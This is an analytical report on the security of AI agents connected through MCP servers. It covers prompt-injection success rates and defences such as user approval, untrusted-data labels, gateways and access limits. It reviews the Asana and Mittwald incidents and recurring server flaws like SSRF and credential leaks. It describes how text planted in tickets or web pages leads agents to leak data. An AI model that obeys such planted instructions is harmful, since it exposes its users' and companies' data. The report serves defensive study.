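Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula usually overstates the risk from repetition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula would predict 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Presumably some situations are much harder to attack than others, and more attempts don't help much in the hard ones.

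An average can also hide a weak spot. In the computer-use test, the attacker succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15, and all of those successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was therefore about 7.5%. A customer whose agent does the vulnerable kind of work faces a much higher risk than the average, and has no easy way to find this out.

A single planted text can also reach many agents. Anthropic notes that text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker having to choose a target. If 10,000 agents read a text that works 0.2% of the time, an average of 20 will follow it, even if the attempts aren't independent. One company may reasonably accept a risk of one in 500, but a vendor with thousands of tenants should expect some of their agents to follow the planted text.

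However, these tests favoured the attacker. The adaptive attackers could practise on the test scenarios and try many times, whereas real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent. Anthropic adds that repeated attempts make detection more likely, but that helps only if somebody is looking, and a small company may not read its logs.

### Asking the user before a tool call

The host can show a tool call to the user and wait for approval before sending it. If the user refuses, the call doesn't run, even if the model is following planted text. The user can also judge whether the call is related to their request, which the vendor's server can't do.

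Approval depends on users paying attention, so it is weakest for the people who use agents most. DevClass points out that it protects users only if they check every detail of each action, which becomes a burden when an agent makes many calls and leads to what the outlet calls "confirmation fatigue". A user who is tired of clicking may choose to allow everything, as Invariant's researchers suspected many do, and the host then stops requesting approval.

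Many applications never ask. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. They searched GitHub up to June 2026, excluded projects with fewer than ten stars, and used language models to classify the code. They checked 30 of the classified projects by hand and found the labels 96.5% accurate, excluding cases the model had marked as unsure.

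Only 37.2% of the applications blocked a tool call until the user approved it. 77.2% had a list or switch for enabling particular servers or tools in advance, and 90.8% kept some kind of log. The most common combination, found in 40.0% of the applications, was a log and a list or switch without an approval step. In 20.0%, there was neither an approval step nor a list or switch to limit which tools the model could call.

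The study records whether an application has an approval step, but doesn't break this down by type of action. An application that requests approval before deleting a record but not before reading one could therefore count the same as one that requests it every time. The 37.2% also includes 5ire, which lets the user allow a tool once, always or never, so a user can turn off approval requests for that tool.

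The sample may also not reflect what most people use, because it contains no closed-source products and gives a hobby project with a dozen stars the same weight as a popular assistant. Some of the applications are developers' testing tools, for which constant prompts would make little sense. Still, the decision to ask the user is becoming more important. Majeed and colleagues cite M. Stein's study of 177,436 tools, which found that those that change something outside the model grew from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

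*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven hosts handle malicious instructions placed in a server's descriptions of its own tools, rather than in a planted ticket. Five of the hosts did not check these descriptions before passing them to the model, and the MCP specification does not require them to. Six hosts ran the same Claude model but had different outcomes, so the host matters. The researchers also conclude that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, but their design can't support that because they barely varied the model.

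A host could reduce approval fatigue by asking the user to approve only calls that can do serious harm. Willison, for example, advises confirming replies that outsiders can see. A support manager who approves five outgoing messages a day may read them all, but would probably stop reading after the fiftieth request to open a ticket. However, the host usually relies on the server's own labels to identify which calls send data out.

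### Labelling what the server returns

The vendor's server can mark the data it returns as untrusted. Supabase's server, for example, wraps query results in a warning. Such a label is easy to add, works with any host, and doesn't require the customer to change a setting.

Supabase's engineers reported in mid-2025 that the warning had made models significantly less likely to follow planted text, including less capable ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5, and that the published attacks had stopped working.

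The engineers nevertheless called the label only a mitigation, because prompt injection remained unsolved and any source of private data was still at risk. The label is just text in the model's context, so nothing forces the model to give it more weight than the planted instruction. The engineers' evidence also came mostly from known attacks, and Anthropic warns that this kind of test can mislead. Their report gave no failure rate, so nobody can compare the label's effect with the figures for newer models.

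A label that the host software could read would be more useful than one meant for the model. If Atlassian's server marked outside tickets this way, the host could require approval for every outgoing message once such a ticket entered the conversation. This rule would hold even if the ticket fooled the model.

### One gateway for the whole company

If 40 employees each connect their own AI applications to several vendors, the company relies on 40 people's settings. With a gateway, the applications connect to the vendors through one piece of software that the company controls. Administrators can then set one list of approved tools, block calls that break company rules, and keep a single log.

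Results from several vendors pass through the gateway, so it can enforce rules that no single vendor could. For example, it could block posts to public GitHub repositories once an agent has read the customer database. Invariant's proposed limit of one repository per session is a rule of this kind.

A gateway usually doesn't receive the user's request, since it handles only the traffic between the application and the servers. Without it, the gateway can't distinguish publishing code at a developer's request from publishing it because of instructions in a stranger's issue. The administrator has to write a rule that blocks both, allows both, or leaves the decision to a person. The gateway also covers only the connections that run through it, so its log may be incomplete if employees connect some applications directly to the servers.

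A gateway is also a valuable target for attackers. MCP forbids token passthrough, so a gateway generally needs its own tokens for each vendor. A company that gives the gateway one powerful credential for all employees risks the caller identity confusion described earlier, with the gateway in the Slack server's role. Separate credentials for each employee avoid this but take more work to manage.

There is little independent evidence on how well gateways work. Majeed and colleagues classified 9.7% of the applications they studied as infrastructure that manages or relays connections to MCP servers, but this figure counts software projects and doesn't show how many companies use them. Many descriptions of gateways come from companies that sell them or related products, including Invariant, and DevClass noted that such tools are not a complete fix. A buyer could reasonably ask a gateway vendor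 how many attacks got through, out of how many, and under what conditions, as Anthropic reports for its models.

### Do only limits on access give a guarantee?

In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". Models have become far more robust since then, but training, labels and probes still only make an agent less likely to obey planted text. User approval also fails some of the time, because users don't always pay attention.

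Limiting access is the only defence discussed here that can guarantee a particular harm won't happen. If an agent's database account can't read the credentials table, repeated attempts don't help an attacker, because the probability in the earlier formula is zero.

The guarantee depends on the limit working as intended. AWS had to repair several read-only modes in 2026, GitHub's Lockdown mode also had a fault, and administrators sometimes grant more access than they meant to. These are ordinary mistakes. Nobody can test a model against every sentence a stranger might write, but a customer can test whether an account can open a table, and a vendor can correct the code for everyone.

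The main objection to such limits is that they make agents much less useful. A support agent needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so if a company removes one, a person has to do that part of the job. Requiring approval for every step has a similar drawback, since people use agents largely to avoid doing each step themselves.

This is a strong objection to limiting a single agent, but a company can also divide the job between two models, as the CaMeL design does. One model could read the ticket and return only a category and an urgency level from a fixed list. Ordinary code would check that answer and pass it, with the ticket number, to a second model that can reach the customer database but never sees the stranger's words. The first model can't be allowed to return a free-form summary, because that could carry the planted instruction to the second. This arrangement suits sorting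 tickets and looking up accounts much better than writing a considered reply to an unusual complaint.

The acceptable risk also depends on what the agent could do. Hardly anyone will mind a one-in-500 chance that planted text makes the agent put a ticket in the wrong queue, but the same chance that it makes the agent publish the company's credentials is too high, particularly as the attacker can try again. It seems sensible to use access limits for the data and actions that a company must keep control of, and to rely on the model's training, probes and approval for the rest.

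Vendors therefore bear a good deal of responsibility. Laboratories can lower the failure rate and hosts can ask better questions, but only a vendor can add finer permissions to its own product. With Atlassian's organisation-wide switch, for instance, a support desk must choose between an agent that can write and one that can't. If the agent could draft replies but not send them, it would still do most of the writing, and the engineer would read each message before the customer could.

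## What happened in the Asana and Mittwald incidents?

Limits on an agent's access protect data only if the vendor's server enforces them. In two incidents, flaws in the vendor's server put customers' data at risk without anyone having to deceive an agent. In Asana's 2025 exposure, a bug could show one customer's data to another. In the 2026 breach at Mittwald, a German web host, an attacker stole customers' session tokens and got into their projects.

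### Asana: a failure of tenant isolation

Asana has more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, and each is a tenant of the same system. Tenant isolation means that one tenant's users can't see or change another tenant's data. Where tenants share databases and machines, the vendor's software usually has to enforce this by recording which tenant owns each item and checking that against the caller on every request. A tool server is a new route to the same data, so the checks have to work there too.

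A mistake in a company's own permissions might show the support manager's project plan to a colleague in another department, while a failure of tenant isolation could show it to a competitor. The company's administrator can't prevent an isolation failure, because none of their settings control what Asana sends to other customers.

Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025. The bug was apparently there from the start, according to UpGuard (2025), a security company that published extracts from Asana's notice to customers. Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and corrected the code. It notified every customer with at least one user of the server on 16 June, and brought the server back online on 17 June.

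The notice told each customer that the bug could have "potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain" to other users of the MCP server. According to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025), those users might have seen task details, project metadata, team information, comments and uploaded files.

Asana added that the exposure was limited to the MCP user's permissions. "MCP user" presumably means the employee whose company's data leaked, since an outsider would have no permissions in that company. If the support manager had connected an agent, anything the manager could open in Asana was at risk, including the tasks and files of colleagues who had never used the server.

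Those colleagues had not accepted any risk, although the manager arguably had. Asana's *MCP Server* page described the server as an experimental beta, provided "as is", and warned of "bugs, errors, or unexpected results". A customer who reads this will probably expect failed requests and wrong answers, so it does little to warn them that files may reach another company.

TechRadar reports that Asana told BleepingComputer the bug affected roughly 1,000 customers. That figure, less than 1% of Asana's paying customers, counts companies whose data others might have seen. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data or that an attacker had used the bug. Asana said the incident was not the result of a hack.

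### When was the data exposed?

Asana's server exposed data to risk for up to five weeks, from its launch on 1 May 2025 until it went offline on 5 June. Some accounts give the wrong dates. In *Asana's AI Connector Leak Exposed Sensitive Data Across Organizations*, on the blog of the gateway vendor Pomerium, Davis writes that the exposure lasted from 5 to 17 June, which is when the server was offline.

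Because of the mistake, a customer checking old records might search only from 5 to 17 June, when there was no activity on the server, and conclude that the company was safe.

The date the exposure ended is slightly uncertain. Asana said it took the server down on 4 June, as soon as it found the bug, but its first public status notice is dated 5 June. Asana may just have posted the notice a day later.

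Davis also presents Pomerium's gateway as a way to prevent what went wrong at Asana. It is hard to see how, since a company's gateway could not have stopped Asana's server from including that company's data in an answer to a different customer.

### What Asana disclosed

Asana's public status notices did not mention a bug for 11 days. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), which reproduces the notices, shows that Asana described the shutdown on 5 June as "maintenance". On the evening of 16 June, Asana announced that it had identified and resolved a bug affecting the server. That notice did not mention customers' data, which Asana discussed in the message it sent to customers the same day.

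Vendors often delay announcing a flaw until they have repaired it, because describing it earlier could help attackers. That reason no longer applied once the server was offline. Asana may have needed time to work out whom to tell, but it eventually wrote to every customer that had used the server, and it could presumably have listed them quickly.

The delay exposed no more data, but it made cleanup harder. Asana asked customers to review what they had obtained through the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else. By then, 12 days had passed since the discovery and more than six weeks since the launch. An agent might have included someone else's task in a weekly summary, and an employee might have forwarded that summary without noticing. Nudge Security therefore advised companies to check their AI-generated summaries as well as their logs.

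Customers could use a form to request logs and metadata about their own MCP users. These records could help show whether the support manager's agent had received another company's data. Finding out who had received the manager's data would require examining other customers' calls, and only Asana could do that for every customer.

Asana said the fault was in its own code and that it had fixed it, but did not publicly explain which check had failed. It offered to send customers a report on the incident's causes once it was complete. CSO Online's *Asana’s MCP AI connector could have exposed corporate data, CSOs warned* reported that Asana had not answered a request for comment by press time, and TechRadar described the company as "relatively silent".

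Asana was more open about a much less serious incident five months later. On 18 November 2025, a fault at its supplier Cloudflare caused errors for about 100 users of the MCP server over three hours. Asana (2025) published a post-mortem on its status page that named the failed component and described planned improvements. A short public explanation of the June bug could also have helped other vendors avoid the same mistake, at little risk to Asana's customers because the bug was already fixed. However, a leak between customers is harder to discuss than an outage caused by a supplier, and a vendor may have legal reasons to be cautious about it.

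Without that explanation, commentators tended to blame the protocol. Kellman Meghu, a security architect at the consultancy DeepCove Cybersecurity, told CSO Online that "MCPs all have this issue". That goes too far, because the vendor is responsible for checking which records belong to a caller, as it is for its website and ordinary API. His complaint that companies had rushed the technology into use is easier to defend, because this bug apparently shipped with Asana's first release.

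### Mittwald: from a first test to 56 projects

Mittwald hosts websites, mainly for web agencies in German-speaking countries. Its customers manage their sites through a control panel called mStudio, and its MCP server let them connect AI assistants to that panel. The company's managing director, Robert Meyer, published a timeline of the breach on 7 November 2026. Cornelißen (2026) summarises it in *Mittwald*, as does the security engineer Marc David (2026) in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*.

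| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 October | The attacker first tests a flaw in the MCP server |
| From 23 October | The attacker behaves like an ordinary customer, registers test accounts and tries simple injection attacks |
| 27 October | The attacker registers another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
| 4 November | Mittwald notices unusual behaviour, locks the attacker's first account, traces the entry point and switches off the MCP server |
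| 5 November | Mittwald blocks projects with traces of the attacker, disables mStudio logins and remote access, and brings in outside investigators |
| 6 November | Mittwald has examined 56 compromised projects and the MCP server, and repeated scans find no others |
| 7 November | mStudio and remote access return, though some websites remain blocked as a precaution |

The first test came on an evening when hosting companies were hurrying to fix PHP2Shell, a flaw in PHP, a programming language many websites use. Meyer said the attacker also disguised the access attempts and used diversions. This may help explain why Mittwald did not notice the intrusion until eight days after 27 October, two weeks after the first test.

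### What a session token opened

The attacker read session tokens but, according to Mittwald, no passwords. A service issues a session token after a user logs in, so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. Like an access token, it works for anyone who copies it until it expires or the service revokes it. Two-factor authentication doesn't prevent someone from using a copied token, because the user passed that check before the service issued it.

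With a stolen token, the attacker could use mStudio as if they were that customer and open any of the customer's projects. An agency employee who looks after 30 clients may have access to all 30 projects, so one token could endanger companies that had never heard of the MCP server. The 56 compromised projects may have come from far fewer tokens.

Unlike the session IDs that MCP removed in July 2026, these tokens were proof of a login, and mStudio accepted them as such.

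Mittwald said it had found no sign that anyone had published customers' data, but the attacker may still have copied some. The company said it would tell affected customers individually whether the attacker had retrieved files, databases or mailboxes, so the public record does not show how much data left its systems.

### How Mittwald and its customers recovered

Mittwald revoked all the tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. It told anyone who had used the MCP server after 27 October to assume that the attacker had compromised their account. According to Cornelißen, it asked those customers to:

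1. change their mStudio password and turn on two-factor authentication;
2. check the API keys, project tokens and SSH keys (which give remote access to a server) in every project, and delete any they don't recognise;
3. replace the credentials for databases, email accounts and outside services stored in their projects;
4. inform everyone else who uses those projects.

The second and third steps are necessary because revoking a stolen token doesn't undo what the attacker did with it. An attacker who had added an SSH user could still log in through that account after Mittwald revoked every token. Someone who had copied a database password could keep using it if the database accepted outside connections. Mittwald told customers to look especially for SSH users they had not created.

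Mittwald emailed the customers who had used the server and gave agencies template messages to send to their own clients, who might not have known that the server existed. On 7 November it also added passkeys, which let customers log in without a password. Passkeys make logins harder to steal, but they would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker took tokens from customers who had already logged in.

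### Is the cause known?

Mittwald had promised a detailed report for the week beginning 9 November, but by Friday 13 November it had neither released the report nor disclosed the flaw. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reported that it was unclear whether the fault lay in Mittwald's own code or in an open-source MCP library. No later news coverage appears to identify the cause.

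On 20 October, the day before the attacker's first test, MCP's maintainers disclosed a flaw in their TypeScript library that could send one client's replies to another (Cornelißen, 2026, *MCP-SDK*). There is no public evidence that this flaw played any part at Mittwald, and the timing alone is weak support for a connection.

Until Mittwald explains the cause, other vendors can't tell whether their servers have the same fault. They probably have nothing to repair if the fault was in Mittwald's own code, but they may still be running the faulty code if it was in a shared library.

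### Did the attacker use AI?

Mittwald believes so. Meyer said the company's logs showed the attacker sometimes taking only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. Martin notes that Mittwald provided no other evidence.

Speed alone doesn't show that the attacker used AI, because an ordinary script can also carry out prepared steps within seconds. Logs that showed the attacker adapting quickly to unexpected errors would be better evidence, but Mittwald has not published any. Martin reported that the company did not immediately respond when asked how it had distinguished AI tools from scripts. Cornelißen later said that Mittwald could not clearly tell the two apart. An attacker in late 2026 could quite plausibly have used AI, but the published evidence does not show that this one did.

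### The second attack came through the website

On the night before 12 November, attackers exploited a flaw in Mittwald's company website. The MCP server had been offline for a week, so this was a separate way in. Mittwald's status page attributed this further attack to the same attackers. The company took the website down and again disabled mStudio, its customer centre and all SSH access.

Mittwald told heise online that nobody had taken over or defaced its website, and that it had found no evidence of access to internal systems. The 56 projects were compromised in the first attack. By midday on 13 November customers could use mStudio, the customer centre and SSH again, and the website returned that afternoon. Customers' own websites and mailboxes kept running throughout the second attack, but agencies lost access to their control panel for the second time in about a week.

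### How the two vendors handled their incidents

| | Asana, 2025 | Mittwald, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the vendor noticed | About five weeks from launch | Eight days from the first successful use of the flaw |
| Notice to customers | 12 days after discovery | A public timeline three days after detection, plus emails to users of the server |
| Data at risk | Tasks, projects, comments and files | Everything the customer could reach in mStudio |
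| Reported extent | About 1,000 customers potentially affected | 56 compromised projects |
| Restoration of the MCP server | After 12 days | Still offline on 13 November |
| Public explanation of the cause | A bug in Asana's code, without details | None by 13 November |
| Full report | Available to customers on request | Promised but not yet published by 13 November |

Mittwald's incident was probably more harmful than Asana's, even though its figure is smaller. An attacker got into 56 Mittwald projects, while Asana's figure of 1,000 counts customers whose data might have reached someone else, possibly without anyone seeing it.

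Mittwald's shorter detection time doesn't prove that it monitored its server better. An attacker who explores dozens of projects leaves unusual activity behind, whereas Asana's bug could have occurred during ordinary requests from honest customers, whose behaviour would raise no alarm. A vendor can look for such faults before launch by setting up two test tenants and checking that neither can obtain the other's records.

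Mittwald notified its customers much better than Asana did. It published dates, the number of compromised projects and instructions for customers while it was still investigating. Notice was also more urgent for Mittwald, because its customers had to replace credentials that an attacker might already have copied. Asana's customers had less to do, but they still had to find and delete other companies' data, and they could have started on 5 June.

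Both vendors switched off their servers on the day they found the problem, which was probably the most useful thing either did. Customers could still use Asana without its MCP server, and Mittwald's customers could use a command-line tool instead. Switching off a server will be harder for a vendor whose customers depend on agents for daily work.

Asana also had customers reconnect to the server themselves when it came back online, so that each company could decide whether to trust it again. Automatic reconnection would have been more convenient, but some companies would have resumed using the server before anyone there had read the notice.

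Neither company has a good record on openness. Asana waited longer to disclose its incident and then gave its full explanation only to customers who requested it. Mittwald volunteered far more at first but left out the fact that other companies most needed. A post-mortem published after 13 November could change that judgement.

### Would narrower or shorter-lived tokens have helped?

Asana's server could return one company's data to another customer who had connected with their own valid token. The bug didn't require a stolen token, and shorter token lifetimes would not have prevented it.

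Narrower access might have reduced the damage. Asana's notice implies that the MCP user's permissions still limited what others could see, so a company that connected an account with access to only a few projects would probably have put less data at risk. A limit written into the token would have been less certain to work, because Asana's server would have had to enforce it, and a server that failed to check which company owned a record could also have failed to check the token's limit.

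In early 2026, Asana's *V2 MCP server now generally available!* introduced a second version of the server, which limits the agent to one workspace that the user picks when signing in. Asana also issues separate tokens for MCP and for its ordinary API, so a stolen token of one kind doesn't work on the other. Asana presented these changes as a response to feedback on the beta and did not mention the 2025 exposure. Dust, an AI agent company, later reported in *Asana MCP update* that Asana had shut down the first server.

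Some customers disliked the new limit. One, at a software house with dozens of workspaces, complained on Asana's forum that the server was no longer comfortable to use. An Asana employee replied that models had wasted time identifying the right workspace, and that the company also wanted "to create a security boundary". The complaint is fair, but the same customer would have had the most to lose from a stolen token covering every workspace.

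Narrower tokens would have limited what the attacker could do at Mittwald. If each token had covered a single project, an agency's token would not have given access to all its clients' websites. A read-only token would have stopped the attacker from changing a site or adding an SSH user, but not from reading any files or stored passwords the token could reach. Cornelißen advises customers of other vendors to check whether they can restrict their tokens in these ways.

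A short lifetime would have helped less. The flaw remained open for eight days, so the attacker could probably have collected a fresh token whenever a customer used the server. If Meyer is right that the steps were seconds apart, even a 15-minute token would have left plenty of time to copy a password or create an SSH user, and either could have kept working after the token expired. Short lifetimes mainly protect customers who connect once and forget about it, because their tokens expire before a thief finds them.

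Audience binding would have solved only part of the problem. mStudio would have rejected a token meant only for the MCP server, so the attacker could have used it only through that server, and only until Mittwald switched the server off. But the MCP server needs its own credentials to make changes in mStudio, and if the attacker can read those, the attacker can take them instead. A vendor therefore also has to restrict what the server's credentials can do, and store them separately from the part of the server that answers requests from the internet.

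## Which coding faults recur in vendor servers and their shared libraries?

The cause of the Mittwald breach remains unknown, but the causes of many other flaws found in 2026 are public. Some are mistakes that unconnected teams each made in their own code. Others were in the official MCP libraries, so any vendor that built on an affected version could inherit them.

### Servers that fetch any address

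A server is open to server-side request forgery (SSRF) when it fetches an address it was given without checking where the address leads. Suppose the ticket system's server has a tool that fetches pages from inside the vendor's network, using addresses the model supplies. Without that check, text planted in a ticket could make the agent request something that only machines on that network can reach.

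The danger comes from the server's position, because internal systems often trust requests from neighbouring machines. Many cloud machines can also reach a metadata service that supplies credentials to the software running on them. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) includes that service among the likely targets. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, submitted the draft to an internet standards body in June.

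A simple list of forbidden addresses doesn't solve the problem, because a domain name can point to a harmless address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects (DNS rebinding). A permitted website can also redirect the server to another address. Syed therefore recommends checking the address when the server connects and again after every redirect. He also recommends using the operating system or container to limit which machines the server can contact, which helps even when the server's own check is wrong.

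### The October 2026 reports

Five organisations have fixed this type of flaw after Syed reported it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*.

| Organisation and server | Fault | Severity and affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: MCP Toolbox for Databases | Followed redirects without checking the destination | High (8.0); 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 | A guard against DNS rebinding, and lists of allowed and blocked address ranges |
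| JPMorgan Chase: documentation search | One tool fetched any URL the caller supplied | Medium, according to Syed; versions unknown | Deployed; details unknown |
| Weaviate (a database company) | A Google module accepted other companies' addresses | Unknown | Only Google's API addresses allowed |
| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate: open-data server | Fetched URLs supplied by organisations that publish data | Unknown | Fixed; details unknown |
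| City of Tangerang, Indonesia | SSRF; details unknown | Unknown | Fixed; details unknown |

Google's case is the best documented. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, dates from 30 July, so Google's customers could have learned of the flaw two months before the press coverage. Google set the severity score itself and recorded no reports of exploitation. Much of what is known about the other four cases comes from Syed, who says JPMorgan's disclosure team confirmed his finding.

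Syed also said that five US federal MCP servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims, still had open findings when Stanciuc wrote on 6 October. There appears to have been no public update by early December. An open finding is a researcher's unresolved report, so it doesn't show that anyone obtained veterans' data.

### Is the cause structural?

In May, Syed argued that SSRF in MCP servers was a structural problem and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would therefore all produce it. The five fixes fit that prediction. JPMorgan's is the strongest evidence because the bank adapted its server from an AWS project that never fetched URLs supplied by callers, so the fault wasn't inherited. Another tool in the same server did check domains, which suggests that the bank's developers knew about the defence but failed to apply it in one place.

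But this prediction was easy to fulfil. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, a security company's series on MCP, calls SSRF an old web vulnerability "in new packaging". Programmers also make the mistake in AI software that has nothing to do with MCP. Barnes (2026), in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes*, describes a moderate SSRF flaw in a toolkit for building chat features, where the server fetched files from addresses that users supplied. And five faulty servers reveal little about how common the fault is without the number that Syed tested. (The security company BlueRock has scanned more than 7,000 servers and found that many were exposed to SSRF, according to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*.)

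By June 2026, the MCP specification had for some time required servers to check their inputs, and servers that support authorization also had to reject tokens meant for another service. Syed's draft is therefore wrong to blame the specification for having no binding security requirements.

Akamai, a cloud and security company, argues more carefully that the protocol deliberately leaves developers to decide how a server deals with the systems behind it, including what privileges it holds there. Akamai's researchers used an AI-supported tool to review about 300 official servers and reported vulnerabilities in three. Apache Doris's server failed to check one of the inputs to a database query. Apache Pinot's did not require remote callers to log in, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.0. Alibaba's let anyone who could reach it look up descriptions of database tables.

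In each of these cases, the server passed a request to the system behind it without a necessary check, which is a different fault from SSRF. Apache patched the Doris server about a month after Akamai reported the flaw. StarTree, which maintains the Pinot server, added a login option within two weeks, but part of the query flaw remained in the code. Alibaba decided not to fix its server.

Three cases out of 300 do not show that the fault is widespread, though Akamai considers them representative of a wider problem and its tool may have missed others. The best argument for a structural cause is probably that MCP makes an old mistake easier to exploit, because tools routinely accept addresses as inputs and a model fills them in after reading untrusted text.

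Repairs can also fail. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53509* (2026) reports that a filter for internal addresses, added to a community server for open-data portals, could still be bypassed. On 2 December, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) reported a critical SSRF flaw, rated 9.2, in the address-checking functions of a community server for fetching web pages. Version 1.2.0 fixes it. It would make more sense for the official libraries to provide one well-tested function for fetching addresses than for every team to write its own.

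### Contentful: sending the key to a stranger

A related fault can leak the server's own credential. Contentful sells a system for managing website content, and its MCP server has tools for exporting and importing that content. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package* (2026), these tools let the model choose which host machine the server would contact, and the server attached its access token to every request. An attacker who could influence the agent's call could therefore have the token sent to a machine they controlled.

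SSRF lets an attacker send requests using the server's network access. In Contentful's case, the attacker could have stolen the token and used it directly, without the agent, until someone revoked it. Audience binding wouldn't have helped, because the token was meant for Contentful and the attacker could present it there. The natural fix is to set the host in the server's settings, where the model can't change it. A customer whose server may have contacted an unfamiliar host also needs to replace the token.

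### The Python library's login flaw

The official libraries, or software development kits, handle the parts of MCP that most developers prefer not to write themselves. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* (2026) includes two flaws in how the Python kit handled addresses chosen by someone else. One let a server make the client fetch an address or read a local file, and the other made clients send credentials to a different site after a redirect.

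The September 2026 advisory concerns sign-in. A client asks the tool server which authorization server to use, and affected versions of the library didn't always check the answer, so a malicious tool server could direct the client to an attacker's login service. The client would then send that service its long-lived client secret, the one-time code from the sign-in and the PKCE secret that normally makes a stolen code useless.

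The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that Cycode, the security company that found the flaw, used the stolen credentials in a test to obtain a working access token. A user might not notice the attack, because the sign-in approval page is genuine. Automated clients don't need a user, which is why the flaw rates 7.5 for them and 6.5 for clients with a person present.

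The flaw affects applications that connect to servers they don't fully control. Servers built with the library are not affected, so a vendor can't fix the flaw for its customers. In versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, the client determines which login service to expect and rejects any other.

For two kinds of automated client, however, the update does nothing until the developer also names the login service that the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 issues a warning about this, but Python hides warnings of that type by default. Developers also have to clear old client registrations once. If an application may have connected to a malicious server, they should replace the application's secret and revoke its tokens.

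### Why updating the TypeScript library may not be enough

On 20 October 2026, the MCP project published five advisories for its TypeScript library. They concern servers and clients that communicate over the web, not local servers that exchange messages directly with the application that launched them. Versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 contain the fixes, but Cornelißen points out that fully addressing three of the five also requires work by each server's developer.

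| What could happen | Severity | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| One client receives another client's reply (2.x versions only) | High | Update and stop sharing one server object between clients |
| A server accepts a token issued for another service | Medium | Update and turn on a new check |
| A single request uses up the server's memory | High | Update and set a limit on inputs |
| A client sends credentials to another site after a redirect | Medium | Update |
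| Experimental background tasks aren't tied to the session that started them | High | Update |

The library matches each reply to a request by number, and clients normally number their requests from zero. If a developer created one server object at startup and used it for all clients, two clients could have requests with the same number, and one could receive the other's data. The official example code showed this arrangement, so developers who followed it probably copied the flaw. The new version prevents the object from being shared, so an affected server stops working properly until its developer creates a separate object for each request or session.

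OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) records almost the same leak in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3. The project fixed that leak in February, but the fault then appeared in the 2.x versions.

The flaw in token checking is more surprising, because the MCP specification has, since June 2025, required servers with authorization to check a token's audience. The library left this check to the developer's code. The new version can check the audience, but only if the developer supplies the server's identity and has that code return the token's audience. If the developer does only the first, the server rejects every request. The library also has no obvious limit to impose on input size, because only the developer knows how large a legitimate input can be.

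Leaving both protections off by default keeps the update from suddenly breaking working servers, but someone who installs it and sees everything running may assume the flaws are gone. The fix for the leak between clients avoids this risk, because the developer can't overlook a server that stops answering. Google addressed another flaw in its Toolbox by having the server print a warning at startup if certain protective settings are wide open (OSV's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026)).

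Meiri, a security researcher at Akamai, goes further than Kale and argues that the July revision of MCP leaves security boundaries entirely to developers. But a library can still block an unsafe setup, as the TypeScript library now does, even if it can't account for a company's rules about who may see what.

### OX Security and the local transport

A host starts a local server with a command in its configuration. In April 2026, the security company OX Security blamed this connection method, known as the local transport, for vulnerabilities in a range of AI products. It promoted a webinar about what it called "Anthropic's MCP Failure".

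One of those products was LiteLLM, a gateway between a company's applications and its language models that can also connect them to MCP servers. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* explains that a logged-in user could add an MCP server and specify the command that started it. LiteLLM ran that command on its own machine without checking it, so a user who could add a server could run any program with LiteLLM's rights. OX rated the flaw critical, and LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.83.7.

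The protocol was probably not to blame for this fault. On a laptop, a user who adds a local server can already run programs. The same feature is dangerous in a product that many people share over a network, because the person who writes the command doesn't own the machine that runs it. LiteLLM's developers could have noticed that difference, although a library that accepted only approved commands would have given them some protection.

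OX recommends running these services in a sandbox (a restricted environment), updating them, and keeping users' input away from any product that has no fix. This advice applies no matter who is at fault.

### Which flaws have attackers used?

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Its first MCP-related entry, added on 2 September 2026, was a different flaw in LiteLLM. According to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in CISA's KEV Catalog* (2026), when a caller's key failed validation, a fallback meant for OAuth logins let the request through. Anyone who could reach the MCP endpoint could then list and call every tool the company had connected.

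The documented effects don't include theft of the company's keys for its AI models, though the tools could still give access to sensitive data. LiteLLM version 1.84.0 fixes the flaw, and CISA set 16 September as the deadline for repairs. The mistake was in LiteLLM's code, although Digital Matters places it in the protocol layer itself. The protocol doesn't tell a server to accept a failed login.

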